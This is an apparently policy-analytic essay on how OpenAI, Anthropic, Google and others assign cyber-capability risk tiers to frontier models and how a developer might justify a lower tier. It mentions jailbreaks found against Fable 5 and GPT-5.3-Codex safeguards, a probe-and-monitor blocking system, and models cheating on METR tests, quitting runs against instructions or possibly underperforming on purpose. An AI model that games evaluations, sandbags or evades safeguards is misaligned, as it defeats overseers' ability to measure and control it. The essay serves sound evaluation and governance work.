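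OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical, which shows the weakness of the narrow reading. If a company can write the standard, decide that it has met it and resume work before announcing the classification, the duty to halt may never stop any work. OpenAI did accept real delays that summer, so it wasn't ignoring the danger. But it should publish a Critical standard before the next model needs one, with controls specific enough for someone else to verify.

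### The smaller GPT-6 models and GPT-6.2

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and placed both at High. It gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The company argued that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and that GPT-6 Luna was weaker. Its Safety Advisory Group considered this enough evidence to recommend placing both models below Critical.

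| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| ExploitGym | Above 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

This argument is stronger than the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, because OpenAI now had a Critical model to compare with. If GPT-6 Sol had Astra's success rate on Sandbox Bench and the results were independent, it would score one or lower in only about 1 in 30,000 runs of the benchmark. The refreshed ExploitBench shows a similar gap, and the models are unlikely to have memorised its answers.

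The comparison shows that GPT-6 Sol is much weaker than Astra, but it could still be Critical, since nobody knows how far above the threshold Astra is. OpenAI also relied on automated tests, without the expert-led work that had been important in assessing Astra. None of those tests involves a complete operation. For that condition, OpenAI in effect assumed that a model similar to GPT-5.6 Sol belonged in the same tier as GPT-5.6 Sol, so any mistake in July's rule-out would carry over to GPT-6 Sol.

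The claim that GPT-6 Sol hadn't improved also depends on the token budget. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher best score on ExploitGym, 30.3%, but used substantially more tokens. With similar numbers of tokens, GPT-6 Sol did better. It might therefore score higher if someone found a way to keep it working productively for longer. That probably wouldn't close the gap with Astra, but OpenAI should have tested it before relying on the comparison.

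Luna's classification is less doubtful. Luna scored well below GPT-6 Sol on every test except Sandbox Bench, where each model beat one target, and it solved nothing on the refreshed ExploitBench.

OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and its 12 successes on Zero Energy are strong independent support for that rating. We can't infer the tier of GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller model OpenAI released alongside Astra, from this rating, because the previous generation's Sol and Astra models were in different tiers.

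## How other developers have classified comparable models

Nearly five months before OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its Critical tier, Anthropic decided that one of its models was too skilled at hacking for public release. Anthropic did not use a tier to make that decision, and two months later it placed a slightly stronger model in the lower of its two cyber tiers.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could autonomously discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with "minimal human steering", and that in many cases it turned the flaws it found into working proof-of-concept exploits. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, called the model "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

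Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, and limited them to cybersecurity work. It reasoned that the skills that made the model useful to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction. The card's cyber chapter doesn't place the model in a tier.

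Anthropic's cyber tiers are separate from its scaling policy. They appear in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to meet a California law. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 summarised them in June. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Tier 2 corresponds to OpenAI's Critical tier, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's scaling policy.

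Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although it described the model's overall cyber abilities as the strongest it had evaluated. Anthropic didn't explain how its results related to each part of Tier 2, and most of its tests were barely relevant to those parts. ExploitBench and Anthropic's Firefox test both use known flaws. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so they can't show whether a model would adapt when someone tried to remove it.

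The most relevant test was OSS-Fuzz, in which the model gets up-to-date builds of open-source programs and no clues about their flaws. Mythos 5 took control of the program's execution in 13 of roughly 830 targets, one more than Mythos Preview. This is some evidence of skill with new flaws, but it doesn't show that the model could run a campaign.

A model can also fall between Anthropic's two tiers. An outside tester concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks from start to finish. This goes well beyond technical help, but a model with this ability can still need people for large-scale operations, which the Tier 1 definition allows. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which AISI found about as capable as Mythos Preview, in the lower tier.

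The next version, Mythos 5.1, produced full exploits in 98.0% of runs on the Firefox test, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was completing more and more autonomous tasks but wrote, "We have yet to see novel offensive capability." Under the June definition, the lack of novel capability keeps Mythos 5.1 out of Tier 2. Anthropic evidently doesn't count a new zero-day exploit as novel offensive capability, since it had already reported such exploits from Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lists novel zero-days among its examples of novel operations.

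Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions near a threshold are "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers data, finds the new model moderately better than the last, and then decides whether it has crossed the line. He was discussing the scaling policy rather than the cyber tiers, and he thinks most of the decisions are good. But his criticism also applies to the cyber tiers, because the June card doesn't name any test result that would move a model into Tier 2.

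### Strong safeguards on a lower-tier model

Anthropic uses its tiers to help decide which protections a model needs before broad release. It gave Mythos 5 more protection than it thought Tier 1 called for because the model's test results were so strong. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks most cyber work, and gave vetted partners Mythos 5 without those blocks.

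The blocking works in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which decides whether to stop the exchange. If it does, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company deliberately made the safeguards strict and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

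In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak. AISI made faster progress against Fable 5, finding a jailbreak that worked on single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

A jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The government had therefore intervened over a model in Anthropic's lower cyber tier when no OpenAI model was in the Critical tier.

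OpenAI later chose a similar arrangement for Astra, so the two companies released their models in much the same way despite giving them labels from opposite ends of their scales. Anthropic has kept its arrangement for Mythos 5.2 and invites organisations to apply for the less restricted version through an expanded verification programme (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The labels mattered more during development. OpenAI paused internal work that lacked the new protections because it was concerned that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review, before wide internal use of Mythos Preview. No cyber tier required this review, which Anthropic held because of the model's general abilities and the damage it might do to internal systems.

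### Google's alert threshold

Google sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level for cyber. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, and that mitigations remained active. Google's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate classification document for the previous model, covers cybersecurity as one of four areas of severe risk.

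Google DeepMind (2025) describes its core tests as early-warning evaluations and applies some protections before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The alert threshold gives Google a reason to act before a model reaches the level that requires a full safety case. Acting early is a sensible way to handle worrying but inconclusive test results.

OpenAI may label a model High as a precaution, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Google officially treats a model that passes its alert threshold as below the capability level unless it finds that the model has reached that level. The same evidence could therefore lead OpenAI to label a model High and Google to give it no comparable label.

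Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so a model could do very well on hacking tests and still fall short of it. High scores alone wouldn't prove that Google classified Gemini 3.1 Pro too low. Google has since released newer models, which need their own assessments.

### Similar scores under different labels

Outside tests make it possible to compare some of these decisions. The table uses AISI's results on The Last Ones and Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, which grades 16 abilities.

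| Model | The Last Ones, completed | ExploitBench, average abilities shown | Cyber label | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts (newer version) | 9.90 | None in the card's cyber chapter | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 of 10 | 10.75 | Tier 1, the lower of two | As Fable 5, with most cyber work blocked |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 4.44 | High, the lower of two | Yes |
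| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Not in Anthropic's comparison | High, the lower of two | Yes, with safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI classified Mythos 5 and Sol consistently, each choosing the lower of its two tiers. The two models did about equally well on The Last Ones, and AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about both, that they could attack small company networks with weak security once they had access.

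The public could use GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview, although the first versions AISI tested did about equally well on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's stronger exploit skills help explain the difference in access, since it showed more than twice as many abilities as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. But OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.5 wouldn't have revealed a gap that large. OpenAI also rates GPT-5.5 Instant as High, so the tier covers models of very different strength.

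The most serious inconsistency is between Mythos Preview and Astra. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a model that autonomously exploits unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems. OpenAI gave very similar reasons for placing Astra in the Critical tier in September.

Much of the difference comes from how the thresholds are worded. Anthropic's Tier 2 description combines complete autonomy, novelty and persistence, whereas a model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions to be rated Critical. A model that can break into many hardened products but can't run a long campaign would be Critical under OpenAI's framework and probably Tier 1 under Anthropic's.

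The evidence may also have differed. OpenAI's experts confirmed that Astra's exploit chain escaped the sandbox of a browser's official release. Anthropic's Firefox test did not include the browser's sandbox, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. An outside tester also found that Mythos Preview couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Mythos Preview therefore may not have matched Astra. But Anthropic also reported zero-days in real products, and if those exploits worked against enough hardened systems without expert guidance, Mythos Preview met OpenAI's exploit condition in April.

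The companies also placed the burden of proof differently. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below Tier 2 partly because it had yet to see novel offensive capability. OpenAI handled Astra as Critical because it could not convincingly rule that level out. Two assessors with the same results and the same threshold could choose different tiers for this reason alone.

The wording of the tier definitions still seems to have mattered most. A demonstration of zero-day exploits was enough for OpenAI to put Astra in its highest tier, but even a perfect one would not meet Anthropic's definition of Tier 2.

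The published ExploitBench scores don't show how close Astra and Mythos 5.1 are, because OpenAI and Anthropic calculated them differently. OpenAI reported 100% for Astra after combining five attempts at each flaw. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If every run had the same independent 54% chance, five attempts at a flaw would produce at least one full exploit about 98% of the time, and the two models would be almost level. But if Mythos 5.1 succeeded every time on about half of the flaws and never on the others, extra attempts wouldn't help, and Astra would be well ahead. Results for each flaw would show how close the models are.

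A government tester could also have compared the models. However, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. The report came just over a week after OpenAI declared Astra Critical, when a shared test would have been especially useful. AISI did contribute to the system card for Mythos 5.2.

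### Whether developers should share one set of tiers

Common tiers would give a label the same meaning at every company. Without them, someone who reads that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model may conclude that no earlier model had similar abilities, although Mythos Preview may have. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses cybersecurity under the company's own framework, while Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk.

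Common tiers would also make it easier to check whether OpenAI may relax its requirements because a competitor has a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards. As long as competitors don't use those labels, OpenAI has to classify their models itself, and it has a commercial interest in how they are classified.

The argument for letting developers set different thresholds is that nobody yet knows the right one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging, even though every member company has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats. If the whole industry adopted one badly worded threshold, every company would miss the same dangerous models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no tier required it to, and a company that only followed a common rule might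 have released the model.

Developers also have different customers and ways of controlling access. A company that sells only to vetted security teams doesn't need the same safeguards as one with hundreds of millions of anonymous users. The forum notes that companies also have to weigh the benefits to defenders, which depend on who the defenders are and what they can do with the model.

These are good reasons for developers to use different safeguards, but they do little to justify describing a model's capabilities differently. Developers should agree on how to report capability while remaining free to choose their own safeguards. As a start, each could publish its results on the same outside tests, with the same scoring and budgets, and state whether its model meets each of OpenAI's two Critical conditions. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 without changing its own tiers, and readers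 would have known whether it disagreed with OpenAI about what the model can do or only about how to classify it.

### Open-weight models

All of this assumes the developer keeps control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and change them. The developer can't monitor those copies, ban an abusive user or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often easily undo that training. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused cyber tasks, but that a few more attempts got past the refusals.

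For an open-weight model, the residual risk is close to the risk without any safeguards. OpenAI could release Astra despite its Critical label because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and Anthropic could repair Fable 5 after a jailbreak. A developer can do neither once the weights are public. A mistake in assigning the tier would be permanent, and a model correctly ruled out of a tier could later reach it if someone fine-tuned it or built better scaffolding for it.

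Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can run one without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to its own systems and keep using the same version. Researchers can study these models in ways they can't study closed ones. Withholding a model that is no better at hacking than those already available would sacrifice these benefits and do little to stop attackers, so the decision to release a model's weights should depend partly on what people can already download.

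AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the leading open-weight model at the time of testing. It did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

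The lag may have been slightly smaller than these figures suggest, since AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models. The open models were also cheaper to use. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek's model got less far on The Last Ones.

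If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and one would match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The projection is still useful for planning because restrictions on a closed model may give defenders only a few months to fix their systems before attackers can get similar abilities without the restrictions.

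Developers of open-weight models should therefore assess a version fine-tuned for hacking, with refusals removed, before they publish the weights. If they can't rule out that this version meets the higher threshold, they should keep the weights private, because they can't recall them once published. A closed developer in the same position can make a precautionary designation and reverse it later.

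## How to justify a classification below the higher tier

A developer that wants to place a model below Critical has to argue from what the model failed to do. OpenAI made that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol in a few paragraphs, so critics had to infer its assumptions. Engineers in other dangerous industries write such arguments out in full so that critics can challenge each step separately.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

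A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying it to frontier AI.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible safety case for hacking ability. The case rests on an inability argument, that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The paper distinguishes this from a control argument (the safeguards would stop the model) and a trustworthiness argument (the model could do it but reliably won't). Only the inability argument is relevant to a tier, because tiers describe capability before safeguards.

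The template works from a broad claim down to test results:

1. The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones.
3. For conventional attacks, it describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically trained person who isn't a security expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
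4. It chooses tests that stand in for each scenario, such as sets of puzzles, and works out which scores correspond to which level of human attacker.
5. It runs the tests and presents evidence that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability.

At each step the developer also records its assumptions and any "defeaters", which are reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

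The template needs some changes to support a classification just below Critical. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest dangerous scenarios, since a model that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones. But a High model may already have passed those tests, so its developer should look for the easiest achievement that would still count as Critical, perhaps a zero-day exploit chain against the weakest product that qualifies as hardened. Failing at that is much better evidence that the model is below Critical than failing to break into the most secure phone on the market, which GPT-6 Astra might not have managed either.

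Novel attacks are a bigger problem. Goemans and colleagues doubted that developers could foresee them well enough to test for them, so they proposed watching for them after release, with plans to revise the safety case and to take the model offline quickly. But monitoring customers can't help with OpenAI's Critical tier, because its safeguards apply during development. The template also leaves out models that attack on their own, which was still a speculative concern in 2024, but both Critical conditions now depend on whether a model can do this.

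Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case for the decision to release a model, but later proposals start the safety case earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that in safety-critical industries, a safety case follows a system from the start of development until its retirement. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal similarly calls for safety documentation before each large training run continues.

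Others doubt how much an inability argument can support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a series of red lines the model hasn't crossed, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems. Apollo Research found in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and noted that such gains may reduce confidence in arguments that rely mainly on inability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and that nobody can be sure a list of scenarios is complete.

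These are good reasons to distrust a finding that relies on a model's inability over the long term. A developer who places a model below the higher tier still has to argue that it lacks that tier's abilities, because tiers describe what a model can do.

### Before testing

The developer should first write down what the threshold means and date the document. For OpenAI's Critical tier, this means defining how many products are "many", which defences make a target "hardened", what counts as a "novel" strategy and which human messages count as intervention. If the definitions first appear alongside the results, nobody can tell whether the results influenced them. A reviewer should ask for the dated version and then apply it to a model whose tier is already settled. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against a fully hardened target, so a developer that adopted Irregular's standard might have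 to conclude that Astra isn't Critical.

Next, the developer should name the missing ability that keeps the model below the threshold. The developer has to rule out both Critical conditions. Each condition has several parts, and a model that lacks any one part does not meet the condition, so the developer needs at least one missing ability for each. For Sol, OpenAI named judgement about exploit development. It named consistency in operations for GPT-5.2-Codex, which it kept below High.

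To justify a classification below the higher tier, a developer should name a specific ability the model lacks. Calling the model "less capable overall" doesn't do this, and neither does citing a low average score, which could hide a few serious successes. A reviewer can ask what single result would prove the developer wrong. If the developer can't describe one, the claim is too vague to test. The reviewer should also ask whether better software could supply that ability.

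The developer then chooses tests for every part of the threshold, including the parts it expects the model to meet. If someone later closes the named gap, the other results will show how far the model still is from the tier. A grid with the parts of the threshold down the side and the tests across the top will show which parts nobody tested. In Sol's case, the row for complete operations against defended networks would have been nearly empty.

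A full grid can still mislead if the developer chose targets that suited its conclusion. Outsiders should therefore pick the targets, and the developer should disclose every test it ran, including any it dropped. Goemans and colleagues also recommend having outsiders check whether the tests are good stand-ins for real attacks.

### During testing

The developer has to show that it tested the model at full strength, with generous budgets, good scaffolding and few refusals. Its evidence should include scores at several budgets and records of failed runs, not just a claim that it used the best available tools. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known method would predictably bring a large gain.

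Reading failed runs is probably the quickest way to catch weak testing, because a run may have ended when a tool crashed, time ran out or the model quit. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular made it continue. An evaluator who let it stop would have recorded some of those runs as evidence that the model lacked the ability. If a model may be underperforming on purpose and the developer can't prevent it, OpenAI's framework allows a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability to replace the measured score.

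The developer then reports its results, the safety margin and its remaining doubts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the EU's AI Act, requires the margin to allow for later improvements in the model and for tests that failed to bring out its full ability. It also suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose last two rule-outs each stopped being valid within months should want a wider margin for the third.

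The limitations listed in a report should affect its conclusion. If the margin would be the same without them, they haven't been taken into account. A reviewer can ask how far each limitation could raise the score, and should also look for failures that don't fit the report's explanation. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own cyber range, but an older model had passed one of the three. The newer model may have failed that scenario by chance or because OpenAI had repaired it, so the failure would have been poor evidence of a missing skill.

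### After testing

Outside reviewers should see the case for the lower tier early enough to change the decision. It is a bad sign if a report names the outside testers but omits how long they had, which version they tested and whether they agreed with the tier. METR's evaluation of Sol shows what an independent reviewer can contribute. METR measured how long a software task Sol could complete, but Sol cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable, according to OpenAI's system card.

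A rule-out also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it sooner. The events should include:

- fine-tuning for customers, new tools or a release of the weights;
- a better way of eliciting the model's abilities;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- a success that contradicts the missing ability named in the argument.

A promise to "continue monitoring" is too weak because it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The justification should name the person who must act and give the date. OpenAI did part of this in November 2025, when it placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but forecast that its models would cross the threshold soon. Less than three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

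Finally, the developer publishes the definitions, number of targets, budgets, successes, failures, human messages and expiry date, which would rarely help an attacker. It should keep details of unpatched flaws, working exploits and jailbreaks private. Readers can check whether it has published enough by trying to reconstruct the argument from the public document. They couldn't do this for OpenAI's VulnLMP campaigns, because the company didn't say how many targets there were.

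### An invented example

Suppose a developer that uses OpenAI's Critical threshold wants to place a new model, Kestrel, at High. It has an outside security firm draw up a long list of fully updated products with their normal defences on. It then defines "many" as at least a tenth of the list. The developer believes Kestrel can build exploit primitives but can't join them into a full exploit chain or recover once defenders react to an attack.

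The firm picks 40 products at random. The developer decides that well-funded attackers might spend $50,000 on computing for each one. It commits to ruling out the exploit condition only if it is 95% confident that Kestrel, at that budget, would succeed against fewer than 10% of the products on the list. For the operation condition, Kestrel will attack 12 differently designed networks with staff on duty, and the limit is 25%.

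| Test | Successes | 95% upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 products, $2,000 each | 0 | 7% |
| The 10 most promising of the 40, $50,000 each | 1 | At least 11% for the whole list |
| 12 defended networks | 0 | 22% |

If the developer stopped after the first row, it would have spent only a twenty-fifth of the budget it had committed to. It could truthfully report that Kestrel had failed against 40 hardened products, with an upper bound under 10%. But a reviewer would notice the unspent budget and see that Kestrel was still improving, since it built primitives for four products at $500 each and for ten at $2,000.

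The developer therefore gives Kestrel the full budget on those ten products. After 60 hours without human help, Kestrel completes an exploit chain against a browser. Nobody tested the other 30 products at full budget, but even if the developer counts them all as failures, the result is one success in 40, with an upper bound of about 11%. This bound is already over the limit, and testing the other 30 could not lower it.

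One browser isn't a tenth of the list, so the developer hasn't shown that Kestrel is Critical. But under its own rule, the developer can no longer exclude that tier, and Kestrel has just done what the developer said it couldn't. The developer should make a precautionary designation that day. Kestrel's failures on the 12 networks don't change this, because meeting either condition is enough.

If the developer wants to reverse the designation, it should name a different missing ability and run a fresh test at full budget. It should not explain the first result away by arguing, for example, that the browser was unusually weak or that "many" should mean a fifth of the list. Either might be true, but the developer could have said so before the test. In a fresh test on 60 new products, no more than one success would bring the upper bound just under 8%. That test would cost up to $3 million in computing,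 which is a lot for a test but not for a company that trains frontier models.

### Who has to prove what

A developer could require proof that a model belongs below the higher tier, or place it there unless someone proves otherwise. OpenAI has used elements of both approaches. Under its framework, a model that stays below the preset scores on automated tests in effect gets the lower tier by default. In February 2026, however, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's "canary" thresholds. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for its High tier, but classified the model as High as a precaution.

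Nobody can prove that a model will never do something, and demanding a full safety case for every minor update would waste experts' time. A sensible rule is to use a set of quick tests as an alarm. The developer may presume the lower tier until a model sets off the alarm, and must then either show that the model is below the threshold or place it in the higher tier. The rule works only if the alarm goes off well before a model reaches the threshold and covers both conditions.

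The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a model belongs in the higher tier, *M* the harm from wrongly placing it below that tier, and *D* the harm from wrongly placing it in that tier. Placing the model in the higher tier does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *M*). If missing a Critical model would do 19 times as much harm as a needless designation, the developer should use the higher tier once *p* exceeds 5%. Estimating *p* requires a judgement about all the evidence, so a developer can't simply read it off a 95% confidence bound.

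Classifying a Critical model too low can do lasting damage. If someone steals weights that the developer protected only to the High standard, raising the tier later won't retrieve them. A needless Critical designation can be reversed, but it can waste time. OpenAI released Astra only about four weeks after its precautionary announcement about the model, and it spent part of that time on safeguards it would have needed anyway. For a model that turned out not to need them, those weeks would have been wasted.

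Defenders bear much of that burden. OpenAI judged Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders a chance to repair systems first, but it warned that this opportunity might shrink. Stronger safeguards also block legitimate work. When OpenAI tested its cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the model responses the monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful. That percentage would be higher in ordinary use, but a security team whose work looks like an attack will often produce similarly difficult cases.

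These drawbacks justify a fast route for vetted defenders and a quick review of precautionary designations, but not a presumption that a model belongs in the lower tier after an alarm. A month's delay is a small harm compared with the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers. The balance would change if a developer made precautionary designations routinely and never reviewed them, because nobody could then tell from the higher tier which models were dangerous.

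### Who decides and who checks

The Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, is made up of company leaders from different departments. They know the evidence better than any outsider could, but a late Critical finding would delay their own company's product.

One way to satisfy the European code is to give an executive the job of monitoring these risks and bar that person from also running research or product development. That separation is a good minimum for anyone who signs a rule-out. It would be better still to have someone argue that the model belongs in the higher tier, and to publish any dissent.

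Outside testers are more independent but have less time, and a short test can refute a developer's argument but can do little to confirm it. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards by hand and found a universal jailbreak. Ten hours would be far too little to rule out a capability, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the same model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

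Testers with only a few days should spend them looking for mistakes in the developer's work. They could pick failed runs at random, rerun the most promising ones with a larger budget and check the human messages. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that 62% to 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits feasible. The survey assumed that auditors would have appropriate access, which they may not get in five days.

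European rules are the most detailed legal check. The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission describes it as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that its safety chapter may also influence expectations elsewhere. Developers who sign it commit to:

- defining measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached;
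- explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate the explanation;
- giving the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test;
- updating the report when the explanation no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

These commitments cover much of the procedure for ruling out the higher tier well, but they concern whether risk is acceptable, not which tier a company announces. A developer with strong safeguards could satisfy the code even if its classification were doubtful. Six months is also too long for cyber, given how quickly time horizons have grown. The code's other triggers are more useful. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a developer following the code would have had good reason to reassess Sol.

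The code also calls for outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A developer can show that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The first exemption has the same risk as OpenAI's argument for its smaller models, since any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but Sol and Astra were released too late to qualify.

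California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and not make misleading statements about doing so. Violations can lead to fines in the millions of dollars. The law penalizes developers for violating their framework but not for writing a weak one, so a company that writes a vague threshold is less likely to breach it. This is another reason to settle what a threshold means before there is a model to classify.

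### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, that its framework required safeguards against misalignment for such models, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

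OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

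Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The critics have the better reading of the text, though OpenAI may well have intended a narrower rule that covers only models that also have long-range autonomy. The framework lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity, and that entry doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI's best evidence is a separate table that lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy, but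 the only condition stated there is that the model has High or Critical capabilities.

OpenAI also applied two burdens of proof in the same system card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on the capability not having been demonstrated, even though its autonomy tests were weaker and its cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would have had to provide the safeguards.

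OpenAI probably couldn't have done so by the release date. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question. The Midas Project considered the company's commitments legally binding under SB 53. But OpenAI addresses its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework, and in July Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. In February, the California attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.
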